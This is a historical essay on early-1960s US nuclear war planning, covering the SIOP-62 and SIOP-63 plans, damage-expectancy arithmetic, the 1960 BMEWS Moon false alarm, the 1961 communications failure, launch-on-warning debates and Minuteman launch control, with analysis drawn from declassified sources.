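Ellsberg thinks Kahn was wrong about whether a doomsday machine could be built inadvertently. In *Omnicide*, an extract from his book *The Doomsday Machine*, he argues that the United States and Russia each have an actual doomsday machine, made up of people, electronics, plans and weapons. The first papers on nuclear winter appeared in 1983, more than twenty years after Kahn's book, and described how smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and destroy harvests around the world. Ellsberg concludes that the American war plans of the early 1960s would have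 starved nearly all of the three billion people then alive, although he does not expect a nuclear war to kill every human.

The number of deaths depends on how much smoke the fires would produce, which is uncertain. Ellsberg also stretches Kahn's definition, because people would still have to give the orders. But planners who did not know about the smoke could not have considered it when they decided how many weapons to buy. Kahn was therefore too confident that a country would recognise a doomsday machine while building one.

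## Computer war games and the first single nuclear war plan, 1955–1962

Kahn's doomsday computer was hypothetical, but by 1960 the American armed forces had computers that simulated wars. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) describes two kinds of war game. In a hand game, opposing teams made the decisions and a control group enforced the rules. In a computer game, a mathematical model replaced the teams and chance determined individual events.

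Air-battle models worked in the second way. Analysts gave the computer each side's bases, aircraft, routes and defences, and a probability for every event that mattered. If they put a bomber's chance of getting past a missile site at 70 per cent, the computer drew a number from 1 to 100 and counted the bomber as lost if the number was above 70. It repeated this for each bomber and each danger, then printed the aircraft lost and the targets hit. Analysts ran the same battle many times to see how far the results varied.

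RAND played many of its games by hand, with Red and Blue teams and umpires, and also used computers to calculate the results of bombing campaigns. The Air Force had its own air-battle models. At the Naval War College in Rhode Island, officers in separate rooms steered imaginary ships and aircraft on the Navy Electronic Warfare Simulator, which opened in 1958. The machine tracked their positions and calculated damage from values the staff had set for each weapon, while umpires followed the whole battle.

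Two later programs were more ambitious. STAGE, the Simulation of Total Atomic Global Exchange, took a war plan for each side and calculated each side's losses in a nuclear war. TEMPER, which Raytheon developed for the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the early 1960s, added politics and economics. Its users supplied figures for the arms, wealth and attitudes of groups of countries, and its equations determined how those countries would react to one another.

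In all of these games, people decided which losses counted and what winning meant. Unlike Samuel's checkers program, none of the programs changed its own rules after a defeat, so none was the kind of learning machine Wiener warned about. The computers used to help write the actual war plan did not learn either.

### One plan, written in Omaha

In the 1950s each major American command wrote its own plan for nuclear war. By March 1960 SAC was due to hit about half of the targets and the other commands the rest, but several commands often planned to hit the same target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the text of a briefing for President Kennedy, states that coordinating conferences had not solved this problem. The Navy was also about to send its first Polaris missiles to sea in submarines.

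Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates wanted one target list and one plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). He argued in *Letter From Gates to Goodpaster* that SAC had the people and equipment to maintain the list and the Joint Staff in Washington did not. SAC's computing power was one reason for putting the planners at its headquarters, according to U.S. Strategic Command, SAC's successor.

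Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations, took his objections to Eisenhower. In his account of the meeting, the Office of the Historian's *Draft Memorandum for the Record*, Burke accepted the need for a single plan but expected SAC's version to be very different from the Joint Staff's. He did not want a "fixed rigid plan" in which one commander set the routes and timing for another commander's forces. General Twining told the president that the Navy would wreck the scheme. Eisenhower thought the question was mainly procedural. He let SAC go ahead but put off a final decision until he could see the result.

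Burke also worried about who could check SAC's work. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record*, he told Gates that the Joint Chiefs must be able to see all the data, including the raw data.

Gates set up the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff near Omaha on 16 August 1960, under SAC's commander, General Thomas Power. In *Army participation in the NSTL/SIOP*, a paper for Burke, Blackburn (1960) counted 146 members from the Air Force, 41 from the Navy, 10 from the Army and 3 from the Marines. Air Force officers headed every division, and those from SAC also kept their SAC jobs.

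The plan's basic aim came not from the staff but from an earlier study under Lieutenant General Hickey. The study had compared attacks on military targets, on cities and industry, and on a mixture of both. It favoured the mixture, which it called the "optimum mix". Eisenhower approved this in February 1960, along with a rule requiring at least a 75 per cent chance of delivering a weapon to each aim point.

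### What people did and what computers did

The staff had about four months to write SIOP-62, the plan for the 1962 fiscal year. Kennedy's briefing describes some of the steps, and SAC's history describes the making of the next plan in more detail. The Pacific commander's representative complained that the methods had hardly changed between the two, so the work on SIOP-62 probably went roughly like this:

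1. Analysts started with more than 80,000 possible targets in a catalogue called the Bombing Encyclopedia and reduced them to 3,729 installations.
2. They gave each installation points for its importance. The whole list was worth about 5 million points.
3. A computer grouped neighbouring installations into "target islands" and looked for the fewest aim points that would cover them. One weapon exploding between an airfield and a factory might destroy both. This left 1,060 aim points.
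4. Planners matched aircraft and missiles to aim points. For each bomber they studied the defences, drew a route and estimated its chance of getting through. If the chance was too low, they improved the route or tried a different aircraft.
5. The commands worked out detailed flight plans, and a computer looked for places where one weapon's explosion would endanger another aircraft.
6. The staff then produced a timing sheet for each bomber and missile. Burr (2007), in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, suggests that the SIOP was essentially a stack of these sheets.

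Timing mattered because the blast, flash or radiation from one weapon could stop the next bomber from reaching its target. Blouin and Ingelido's *Note From the Secretaries to the JCS* circulated the ground rules of September 1960, which required each command to specify how much time and distance its aircraft needed from every type of explosion. All the forces timed their flights from a common moment, E-hour, and the aircraft carried spare fuel so they could speed up or slow down before reaching enemy territory.

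Later bombers also depended on earlier ones. The first weapons were to destroy air defences along the border, opening corridors for other aircraft to reach targets further inside. Cancelling an early strike might therefore expose the bombers that followed.

George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, visited Omaha with two colleagues in early November 1960. The briefers stressed how objective their procedure was and how much they used computers. In *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower*, he reported that so many steps required judgement that the points and the calculations based on them were "of very secondary importance". The staff had worked out two very important parts of the plan by machine and then redone them by judgement, in effect discarding the machine's results. Censors have deleted the passages that would identify them.

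The points were a matter of judgement. SAC had one scale for military targets and another for cities and industry. The staff found that it could not combine them mathematically, so it invented a third scale, OMEGA. Burke, in *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers*, called this an arbitrary judgement with "no real mathematical validity".

### Damage expectancy

Damage expectancy is the probability that an attack will do a given amount of damage to a target. For a single weapon, it is the product of the chances that the weapon will survive until launch, arrive, and destroy the target. If these chances are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, the damage expectancy is about 0.5.

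If each weapon has a chance *p* of success and the weapons fail independently, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.5:

| Weapons aimed at the target | Chance that at least one succeeds | Added by the last weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 points |
| 2 | 75% | 25 points |
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5 points |
| 4 | 93.8% | 6.3 points |
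| 5 | 96.9% | 3.1 points |
| 6 | 98.4% | 1.6 points |

If each weapon has a 50 per cent chance of success, a planner who has to be 75 per cent sure of success needs two weapons. Being 90 per cent sure takes four, because three fall just short, and being 97 per cent sure takes six. On average three of those six would succeed, although one would have been enough. Burke warned that requiring such high certainty reached "the flat part of the curve", where each extra weapon adds very little.

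Blackburn reported that the planners wanted an "assurance" of as much as 97 per cent for about 200 aim points. Assurance was the chance that a weapon would reach its release point, whatever damage it then did, but the same formula applies. SAC's history gives the average assurance in SIOP-62 as 85 per cent, well above Eisenhower's minimum.

Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working at the White House, gives slightly different averages in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961). A weapon had a 56.8 per cent chance of detonating on target, and an aim point had an 87 per cent chance of being hit at least once. Spreading the weapons evenly, at about 3.2 per aim point, would have raised that chance to about 93 per cent, so the planners had probably assigned more weapons to some targets than to others.

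These figures left out the first factor in the product. SIOP-62 made no specific allowance for bombers and missiles that a Soviet attack would destroy on the ground. If an attack destroyed half of them at random, an average weapon's chance would fall from 56.8 to 28.4 per cent. Three weapons together would then have a 63 per cent chance instead of 92. The published averages were therefore more believable for an American first strike than for retaliation.

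The formula also overstates the benefit of extra weapons if they share a fault, such as a wrong map position for the target. The staff reduced this danger by assigning different types of aircraft and missile, from different bases, to the same target.

Officers argued over nearly every probability in the calculation. SIOP-62 assumed that unknown defences would destroy 1 per cent of aircraft for every 100 nautical miles flown. The Atlantic and Pacific commands wanted to drop this factor from the next plan, but Power halved it instead. The two commands also objected to the deduction for darkness and bad weather, which affected carrier aircraft. Power kept it because he preferred to be pessimistic about what American forces could do.

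Pessimism of this kind makes an attack larger, even though it sounds prudent. Aircraft that could not bomb reliably at night or in bad weather had an average chance of success of only 35.5 per cent. A planner would need six of them to be 90 per cent sure of a target, but only three weapons of average reliability.

### Weapons, targets and deaths

The declassified totals for SIOP-62 do not agree with one another, probably because the staff kept amending the plan as forces and intelligence changed.

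| Record | Aim points | Weapons carried by the alert force | Weapons carried by the full force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaysen's memorandum | 1,077 | 1,447 | 3,423 |
| Kennedy's briefing | 1,060 | 1,685 | 3,267 |
| SAC's history of SIOP-62, as reported by Burr | 1,043 | Not given | Not given |

The alert force was the part of the force that could launch almost at once. Kennedy was told in his briefing that the full force needed at least 14 hours to prepare, while Kaysen gave the figure as more than 28 hours. Later writers have put the full attack at about 7,800 megatons, but censors removed the official totals from Kaysen's memorandum.

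Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) takes its death estimates from a June 1961 Joint Chiefs report. Kaysen supplies the figures for eastern Europe and the Chinese percentage for the alert force.

| Country or region | Deaths from the alert force | Deaths from the full force |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 80 million (37%) | 108 million (54%) |
| China | About 65 million (10%) | 104 million (16%) |
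| Eastern Europe | 1.4 million | 4 million |

These figures add up to about 146 million deaths from the alert force and 216 million from the full force. The Soviet figures are inconsistent, since 54 per cent of the stated population of 217 million is 117 million.

All of these estimates are probably too low, because they included fallout effects for only the first 72 hours and assumed that people would have considerable shelter. They also excluded deaths in the United States and allied countries. Ellsberg gives the Joint Chiefs' prediction as 600 million, which must rest on a much wider count. The Joint Chiefs did not expect even this attack to disarm the Soviet Union. They estimated that a US first strike would severely damage 42 per cent of the Soviet strategic attack forces.

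### Objections inside the government

Kistiakowsky thought SIOP-62 was the best plan that could be expected in the circumstances and recommended putting it into effect, but he wanted a review of the damage criteria, the emphasis on military targets and the programming of the computers. Flaws in the calculations mattered little while the plan used thousands of weapons, because the expected damage was enormous anyway. They would matter more when planners had to work with the smaller force that might survive a surprise attack. An inefficient plan could then produce false "evidence" that the United States needed more weapons. Power replied that Kistiakowsky did not fully understand the staff's procedures, but the Atlantic commander's representative in Omaha largely agreed with the criticism.

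The Army, the Navy and the Atlantic and Pacific commands complained that the damage criteria counted blast but not fire or radiation. Under these criteria, a city like Nagasaki would need three 80-kiloton weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves"* (2004). One bomb of about 22 kilotons had devastated Nagasaki. Blackburn made a similar comparison with Hiroshima. He suspected SAC of manipulating intelligence to suit its policy, though he was still looking for proof.

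The Joint Chiefs had set limits on the fallout radiation that could reach friendly countries and American troops. To reduce local fallout, planners planned to explode many weapons in the air rather than on the ground. But their dose calculations counted only one weapon at each aim point and ignored any Soviet explosions. Burr reports that even so the plan exceeded the limits.

Both SAC and its critics had interests at stake. The Navy wanted a larger part for Polaris, and the Army wanted to keep some nuclear forces for its own commanders, while a long target list helped SAC argue for more bombers. Admiral Roy Johnson, a deputy director of the planning staff, later said that overkill had built up SAC's prestige and created a need for a larger budget. Whatever either side's motives, the planners' standard was plainly out of line with what a much smaller bomb had done at Nagasaki.

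The commandant of the Marine Corps objected that the plan had a single target list for all the Communist countries, whether or not they were at war with the United States. China could therefore lose tens of millions of people in a war that began over Berlin. Kaysen's list included 78 Chinese urban and industrial areas, and the alert force alone was to attack 49 of them. The plan did allow the president to withhold some strikes on the Soviet Union's eastern European allies, provided that bombers could still attack their air defences.

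Gates, the Joint Chiefs and the senior commanders met in Omaha on 1 and 2 December 1960 and approved the plan. Burke wrote that they approved it after a very smooth presentation, without studying it and before the target list was available. Eisenhower reportedly said later that the plan frightened the devil out of him. The plan came into force in April 1961.

### A war game cut short

Power ordered a war game of SIOP-62 on 5 December, in both hand and computer versions. Burke wanted a separate group in Washington to test the plan, because the Omaha staff would otherwise be inspecting its own work.

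In August 1961 the Navy sent Omaha the results of its own simulation. Power thought its assumptions were unrealistic, but he was more upset that civilian organisations had taken part and might have learned the weaknesses of American forces. The Navy was confident that no secrets had leaked. Power stopped all the staff's hand games and had the material destroyed, including the war plan written for the imaginary Soviet side. The Joint Chiefs then barred civilian contractors from war games of current plans.

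The computer version survived in much reduced form. It examined how losses on the ground would affect the attack with either a third or half of the American force on alert. The study found that enemy action caused most losses before launch and that a larger alert force would deliver more weapons. Wohlstetter had made much the same argument in 1958, and it did not require a computer. The abandoned hand game might have been more useful, because an opposing team could have done something the planners did not expect.

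### Kennedy's briefing

On 13 September 1961, during a crisis over Western access to Berlin, the Joint Chiefs of Staff explained SIOP-62 to Kennedy. The plan's 14 options differed mostly in timing. Option 1 launched the alert force, and the later options added forces as they became ready. Kennedy could use the plan to retaliate or to strike first, but the Joint Chiefs told him it was "designed for execution as a whole".

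The Joint Chiefs acknowledged that the president could order bombers not to attack cities, but called this a grave risk. Nobody could quickly rework the plan once the order had gone out, and weapons held back might not survive. The chiefs doubted that the Soviet Union could recognise a limited attack, since about 800 of the 1,000 or so aim points were military and many were near cities. An attack that spared the cities would still kill many millions of people. The chiefs also wanted a simple plan because an enemy attack would probably disrupt communications and headquarters.

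Kaysen had criticised this reasoning eight days earlier in his memorandum to General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser. He asked whether killing more than a third of the Soviet population was an appropriate next step after Soviet troops had driven back three Western divisions at the German border. He also thought the plan's mass bomber attack would warn the enemy, and so help to fulfil the plan's own prediction that some Soviet weapons would always get through.

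As an alternative, Kaysen sketched a raid on 88 aim points, covering bomber bases and missile sites. The first wave had to reach 62 of them. A third of these were close enough to another target for one bomber to attack both, so 41 bombers would be enough. To allow for losing a quarter on the way, 55 would have to set out. Kaysen estimated that the initial raid would kill fewer than a million people, perhaps not many more than 500,000.

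The sketch optimistically assumed that the bombers would fly in low without being detected and that Soviet air defences would shoot none of them down. Even a few large Soviet weapons, if they survived and reached American cities, could kill between 5 and 13 million people. Kaysen asked for detailed studies and did not claim that the raid would work. But his simple arithmetic showed that many of the deaths expected under SIOP-62 resulted from the choice of targets.

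The plan also made positive control less reassuring. If SAC launched its bombers on a false alarm and recalled them after six hours, they would need about eight hours on the ground before they could take off again. Kaysen feared that once the force was in the air, this delay would tempt commanders to treat any alarm as real to avoid being caught unprepared.

### Where the rigidity came from

Kaysen listed several reasons for the plan's rigidity, and none was the use of computers. Military planners expected the Soviet Union to attack cities whatever the United States did, so they saw little point in sparing Soviet ones. To them, victory meant ending the war less damaged than the enemy. They also feared that a surprise attack would leave scattered forces unsure which of several plans to follow, and that the Soviet Union would be less afraid to attack if it learned of any American restraint.

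Service rivalry and SAC's preferences made matters worse. The staff assigned a target to every weapon that the commands contributed and kept none in reserve. SAC's existing plans already took much the same approach. Burke had predicted something like this. A transcript from the National Security Archive records him telling the Navy secretary that every other command's plan would depend on the one in Omaha.

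A shortage of computing probably contributed to the plan's inflexibility. Planners took months to assign and time thousands of weapons, partly by hand, so they could not revise the whole attack during a crisis. Faster machines and better programs might have made the plan more flexible, and Kistiakowsky wanted more effective use of mathematics. The computers did harm mainly by making the plan look more objective than it was, which may have discouraged officials from questioning the judgements behind it.

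SIOP-63 provides a useful test, because the staff worked under new orders with similar methods and fewer people. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, wanted a president to be able to spare cities and keep forces in reserve. The Joint Chiefs' new guidance divided the attack into three tasks. Task I covered nuclear forces, Task II covered other military targets outside major cities, and Task III covered military forces in cities, industry and government. The president could combine them in five ways:

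| Option | When the United States would use it | Tasks carried out | Tasks held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Before an expected enemy attack | I | II and III |
| II | Before an expected enemy attack | I and II | III |
| III | On warning of a surprise attack | I | II and III |
| IV | On warning of a surprise attack | I and II | III |
| V | On warning of a surprise attack | I, II and III | None |

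The president could also exempt China or any of the Soviet Union's allies from each option. The staff finished the plan about eight months after receiving the guidance. They had much more work to do, because a single aircraft might need a different target for each option. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that two of McNamara's officials advised him before his June 1962 briefing that he would not need to reject the plan. The plan took effect on 1 August and was in force during the Cuban missile crisis.

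The same organisation produced such different options, which is good evidence that its earlier orders mattered more than its machines. But the new plan was less flexible than it looks in the table. Under the guidance, planners had to favour Option V, the all-out attack, whenever the options conflicted. They gave Option III the lowest priority, and General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted that anyone would ever use it. Two of the remaining three options that spared cities required the United States to strike first.

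The Joint Chiefs also continued to demand very high damage. They asked for a 90 per cent expectation of severe damage to bomber bases, known missile sites and similar targets, and for enough weapons in reserve to damage 70 per cent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities. Predicted fallout still exceeded the official limits in some cases.

SAC's historians counted as many as 4,000 courses of action in SIOP-63, but a president could choose among them only if his orders reached the forces. Vice Admiral Edward Parker, Power's former deputy on the planning staff, doubted that communications would survive a nuclear attack and preferred to trust each commander to do his best with what he had.

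## False alarms and the case against firing on warning, 1960–1962

Three of the five options in SIOP-63 assumed that someone would recognise a surprise attack before the first warhead landed. Recognising a missile attack depended on BMEWS, whose first radar site, at Thule in Greenland, began operating on 30 September 1960. Five days later, the rising Moon set off the system's highest alarm.

### How an echo became an alarm

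Thule had four search antennas, fixed reflectors 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. As Ray describes them, each produced two fan-shaped beams, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7 degrees. The system was supposed to detect a missile in stages:

1. The climbing missile crossed the lower fan, and its echo gave its direction, distance and speed.
2. It then crossed the upper fan, which gave a second position.
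3. A computer called the missile impact predictor used these positions to estimate where the missile had come from and where it would land.
4. Displays at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed the launch and impact areas, the minutes left until the next impact, a summary of the threat and the alarm level. SAC and the Pentagon were to receive almost all of the same information.

In 1957 the Air Force asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects. It also planned to give Thule tracking radars, which could follow a single object and so reduce false alarms, but left them out of the first stage to save money. Builders finished the first in July 1961. According to NORAD's history of early 1961, Thule became fully automatic on 31 January, so in October 1960 its staff probably passed warnings to Colorado by voice or teletype.

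### The Moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960 echoes appeared in the lower radar fan at Thule, and the alarm at NORAD went to level five. According to Ray, echoes appeared in the upper fan 20 minutes later, as the Moon climbed into it. Twenty minutes is about half the flight time of an intercontinental missile, so a real missile would have passed from one fan to the other much sooner.

A radar measures distance by timing the echoes of its pulses. An echo from 2,500 nautical miles, the estimated range of the search radars, takes about 0.03 seconds to return. The Moon's echo took 2.6 seconds, as Time's *Reaching for the Moon* explains, and looked on the screens just like one from a much nearer missile. The radar had probably sent out more pulses by then, so the equipment treated the late echo as a quick return from one of them.

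Wainstein and colleagues report that the computer predicted no impact points, and that both NORAD and SAC treated the alarm as false. *Time*'s account of a television re-creation of the night adds that the computers showed no point of origin either. The NORAD commander could therefore reject the warning without knowing its cause. An investigation later identified the Moon as the cause. But in *Time*'s more dramatic profile, Brainerd Holmes, the BMEWS project manager, worked it out at home when somebody described the signals to him by telephone.

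Popular accounts differ on how many missiles the system reported. Fryklund (1962), in the Washington Star article *4-Minute Nightmare*, gave the number as one. The television programme described more than a hundred objects crossing the pole. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports dozens of missiles, and Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* reports nearly 1,000. The last account also places NORAD's officers inside Cheyenne Mountain, but they were in a three-storey building at Ent Air Force Base. Neither Ray nor Wainstein and colleagues give a number, so the real one is unknown.

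The story that the computer was 99.9 per cent certain of an attack has no better support. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, repeats it without giving a source, and it does not appear in either official history. The closest figure in Ray is 99 per cent, but this was the chance planners expected the system to have of detecting a real missile raid once its search and tracking radars were working together, which is different from the chance that an alarm is real.

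Writers also confuse the alarm with the response to it. Level five was a reading in the warning system, not an order to any forces. *Time*'s profile describes bombers poised on the runways and a "frantic flap" across the continent, while Fryklund wrote only that SAC responded quickly and stopped well short of war. SAC may have taken some precautions, but the official histories record no general alert. Those histories are not entirely independent, because Wainstein and colleagues relied partly on the armed services' own accounts, and the services had reason to make the night sound calm.

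A machine set to fire at level five would have started a nuclear war when the Moon triggered the alarm. One that also required a predicted impact point would have held its fire. The officers held back for much the same reason, since their best clue was that the computer had not predicted an impact point. The incident is strong evidence against firing on a single alarm signal, but weaker evidence that people will always judge better than a written rule. The officers' advantage was that they could use the clue even though nobody had planned for a false alarm caused by the Moon.

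Engineers soon blocked the Moon's echoes from reaching the computer, but other false alarms followed. Some came from signal generators that technicians used for maintenance, and others from vehicles driving near the antennas. These alarms appeared in only one fan and did not worry NORAD's staff much. Satellites and their fragments were more deceptive because they crossed both fans, at Thule and at the second site in Alaska. Engineers installed a filter for them in July 1961. The engineers were repairing each fault after it appeared, which was the limitation Wiener saw in fail-safe devices.

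### What an alarm is worth

The chance that an alarm means a real attack depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Suppose the chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 100,000, the sensors detect 99 per cent of attacks, and they give one false alarm a year. In 100,000 days, or about 274 years, there would be one attack on average and about 274 false alarms. The chance that an alarm means an attack is therefore 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 274), or about 0.4 per cent.

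All these figures are invented, but changing them one at a time shows which matter most.

| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm means an attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Sensors detect 99.9% of attacks | 0.4% |
| One false alarm every ten years | 3.5% |
| Crisis, with a 1 in 1,000 daily chance of attack | 27% |
| Crisis, with a 1 in 100 daily chance of attack | 78% |
| A second, independent sensor of the same quality gives an alarm within the same 15 minutes | 99% |

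Adding a second sensor helps far more than improving detection, which makes almost no difference. If the second sensor shows nothing, the chance of an attack falls from 0.4 per cent to about 1 in 28,000. This works only if the two sensors do not share a source of error. A satellite crossing both of Thule's fans, for instance, would produce two signals without independently confirming an attack.

In this example, even a 0.4 per cent chance of nuclear attack is 360 times the chance on an ordinary day. That would justify waking a general, checking other radars and perhaps starting the engines of some bombers, but it would be a terrible reason to fire a missile.

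### Four minutes without a line

Before dawn on 24 November 1961, during the Berlin crisis, lights on a board at SAC's underground headquarters near Omaha indicated that something was wrong with the BMEWS radars. An enemy might well destroy these radars at the start of an attack. When officers tried to call the air-defence headquarters in Colorado Springs, the lines were dead.

Fryklund's article, published the following April, is the fullest early account. General Power had no intelligence reports of Soviet preparations for a strike, and analysts thought the Soviet Union had only enough missiles and bombers to wound the United States. But SAC believed that, in theory, its duplicate circuits made it impossible for an accident to cut off contact with BMEWS and Colorado Springs at the same time. Power ordered every bomber on alert to taxi to the runway and prepare to take off.

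Communications returned after just over four minutes, and it was soon clear that there had been no attack. Power let the bombers continue to the runways as a precaution. Half of SAC's bombers were ready to take off 12½ minutes after the first order. Power then sent them back to routine alert.

The supposedly separate lines all ran through one junction, and the fault was there. Power did not know about the junction, so the silence seemed to be much stronger evidence of an attack than it was. Suppose two independent lines each fail on one day in 1,000. Both should fail on the same day only once in a million days, which is rarer than the attack in the earlier example, so an attack would seem the likelier explanation. If both lines pass through a junction that fails on one day in 1,000, an accident is about 100 times likelier than an attack.

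Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* says that a telephone switch in Colorado caused SAC to lose contact with three BMEWS sites, but only two were working in 1961. The British site did not begin operating until September 1963. The paper also says that a bomber averted a response by contacting one of the radar sites directly. Fryklund's article does not mention the bomber, though it closely followed the version given by Pentagon officials, who were eager to show that their safeguards worked.

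The safeguards worked to the extent that Power chose a step he could reverse, and under positive control the bombers would have turned back even if he had launched them. But the failure also exposed the danger in the Atlantic commander's orders, which allowed him to treat a complete loss of communications as evidence of an attack on the United States, even though a broken junction could have caused much the same loss.

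### Radar errors during the Cuban missile crisis

Missiles fired from Cuba would have bypassed BMEWS, which faced north. So in October 1962 the Air Force hurriedly assigned three radars to watch the island, in an operation called Falling Leaves. Scott Sagan later studied the operation's official records and found no reports of serious false warnings during the crisis.

Other accounts describe a radar display that wrongly showed a missile flying from Cuba towards Tampa, Florida. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) confirms that false warnings occurred during the crisis, some involving NORAD, and that they remained virtually unknown for many years. This shows that the official reports were incomplete, but the evidence is too thin to reconstruct events minute by minute.

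A false alarm in that month was probably more dangerous than the one in 1960, because commanders had better reason to expect a real attack. New equipment rushed into use was also likely to produce more errors. Sagan argued similarly that if political tension had been higher during the computer failures of 1979 and 1980, officials might have launched bombers or done something worse.

These incidents cannot show how often an automatic system would have started a war, because no machine had the authority to fire in any of them. They also do not show that human checking was reliable enough, because there were only a few alarms and people were helped by a missing prediction, another source of information or a response they could reverse. Missiles threatened to make the response irreversible.

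### The appeal of firing on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. It appealed to planners because missiles too vulnerable to survive an attack could still be used if they were launched before it hit. Jerome Wiesner, a scientist at MIT, briefed Eisenhower on 3 June 1959 about infrared sensors that could detect a launch early enough for the United States to fire its own missiles before they were destroyed. According to the National Security Archive (2019), Wiesner and the other science advisers doubted that a planned warning satellite, MIDAS, would work. They were more interested in putting the sensors on high-altitude U-2 aircraft.

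General Lauris Norstad, the NATO commander in Europe, wanted a missile force that could react two to five minutes after a warning. Civilians at the State Department were less enthusiastic. Gerard Smith, the department's head of policy planning, pointed out that Norstad also said the force must be able to survive an attack. If it could, Smith saw no need for "instant reaction".

The National Security Council's Planning Board made the most basic objection, that missiles, unlike bombers, were "irrecallable". The board doubted that BMEWS or its successors could give early warning with high confidence, and thought it essential not to launch missiles because of a false alarm. It also thought fifteen minutes was hardly enough for leaders to assess a warning, decide what to do and send the order.

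Robert McNamara was more confident about the timing. In November 1961, the month of the communications failure, he told Senator Stennis that fifteen minutes would be enough to assess the warning, hold an emergency conference with the president and send the order. He said SAC could then launch all its alert bombers, all its Atlas E missiles and a third of its Atlas Ds before enemy weapons arrived. He was describing what the forces could do, and his statement did not commit a president to launching them.

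Wainstein and colleagues report that in exercises during the 1960s, national leaders had to decide on retaliation knowing at best that some number of warheads was on the way, roughly when and where they would land, and perhaps which country had fired them. With so little information, a president could hardly choose sensibly between sparing Soviet cities and destroying them. A warning still let crews begin a missile's countdown and hold it shortly before firing, which saved time without committing anyone to war.

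### When an alarm makes attack look sensible

Schelling's model of mutual fear helps to explain why vulnerable weapons make a false alarm so dangerous. With his original values, a calculating government does better to attack once it puts the chance of being attacked above 50 per cent. An alarm on an ordinary day puts that chance at only 0.4 per cent, but an alarm in the worst crisis in the table puts it at 78 per cent. Holding back is then worth 0.22 × 1 − 0.78 × 0.5, or −0.17, while attacking is worth 0.22 × 0.5, or 0.11. The government would therefore attack, even though the alarm could still be a false one caused by the Moon.

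If both sides protect their weapons so that a surprise attack gains the attacker only 0.2 and the victim loses only 0.2, attacking becomes the better choice only above 80 per cent. The same alarm falls just short of that threshold, so better protection prevents a war even though the radar has not improved. Schelling wanted forces that would not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory when the lights start flashing".

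Each government also has to worry about false alarms from the other's radar, a risk its own leaders cannot remove by being careful. If each system gives one false alarm a year on average, and both governments would fire on any alarm during a two-week crisis, the chance of at least one false alarm in those two weeks is about 7 per cent.

McNamara also put protection ahead of earlier warning. In August 1962 he ruled against deploying MIDAS because it was expensive, it duplicated other warning systems, and hardened silos had made early warning less important. General Bernard Schriever, whose command was developing the satellites, lobbied the Air Force secretary to get the decision changed. A witness later recalled that McNamara was furious when Schriever defended MIDAS as a means of launching on warning. McNamara reportedly replied that the United States would never launch on warning while he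 and Kennedy were in office, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive.

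## Locks, Minuteman and the public quarrel over who may launch, 1960–1965

The Minuteman missiles that McNamara was counting on to survive a surprise attack also had a control problem, because the original design launched them fifty at a time. Each missile burned solid fuel, stood in an unmanned underground silo and could launch within about two minutes of an order. A squadron had fifty silos and five underground control centres, each with two officers in charge of ten missiles.

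The U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961), written by scientists and engineers under James Fletcher, describes the system about a year before the first missile was due to enter service. A launch would have gone roughly like this:

1. SAC headquarters sent a coded order, which the two officers in a control centre authenticated.
2. The officers sent a launch command over buried cables to all fifty silos.
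3. The missiles fired when a second control centre sent the same command. If none did, they waited several hours and then fired anyway, so that a single surviving centre could still retaliate.
4. During the wait, another centre could send a command to inhibit the launch. A further launch command overrode it, since otherwise one saboteur could have stopped the squadron from firing.
5. The missiles left either together or one after another at preset intervals.

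A president could therefore hold back whole squadrons but not part of one. The National Park Service's *Backbone of the US Nuclear Arsenal* gives the smallest unit as the ten missiles under one control centre, but Fletcher's committee, which studied the wiring, put it at fifty. Either way, Colonel Edward Hall and his engineers had designed the system for a single massive attack, so it did not suit a war plan that was supposed to spare cities.

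Kistiakowsky had told Eisenhower, probably in February 1960, that planning for Minuteman's communications and command was still preliminary and growing more complex. He complained mainly that the estimated cost of each missile had risen from $0.5 million to $1.5 million in a year or two. The memorandum does not mention selective fire or a way to stop a launch, so it is weak evidence that he foresaw the problem. McNamara wrote to the Air Force about Minuteman's flexibility in April and July 1961, and Fletcher's committee began work that summer.

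### People replaced by a machine

The committee compared a Minuteman squadron to one big digital computer operating fifty missiles. Existing safety rules for nuclear weapons mostly governed what people did, but in Minuteman a machine had taken over much of the work, and changing a machine took longer than changing a procedure. The committee rated the risk of accidentally launching one missile as unsatisfactory. It thought the risk of accidentally launching a whole squadron was lower, but still "marginally high".

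The Air Force had set extremely small limits on the calculated chance of an accidental launch. The committee replied that these figures meant very little, because the chance that engineers had missed the worst way the system could fail was much larger. For example, engineers might calculate a chance of 1 in 10 billion over ten years. If there is also 1 chance in 1,000 that they have overlooked a fault, and such a fault would cause a launch in 1 case out of 100, the real risk is about 1 in 100,000, nearly all of it from the overlooked fault. The engineers on the committee wrote that the only effective test of safety would be 600 armed missiles scattered across the northern United States.

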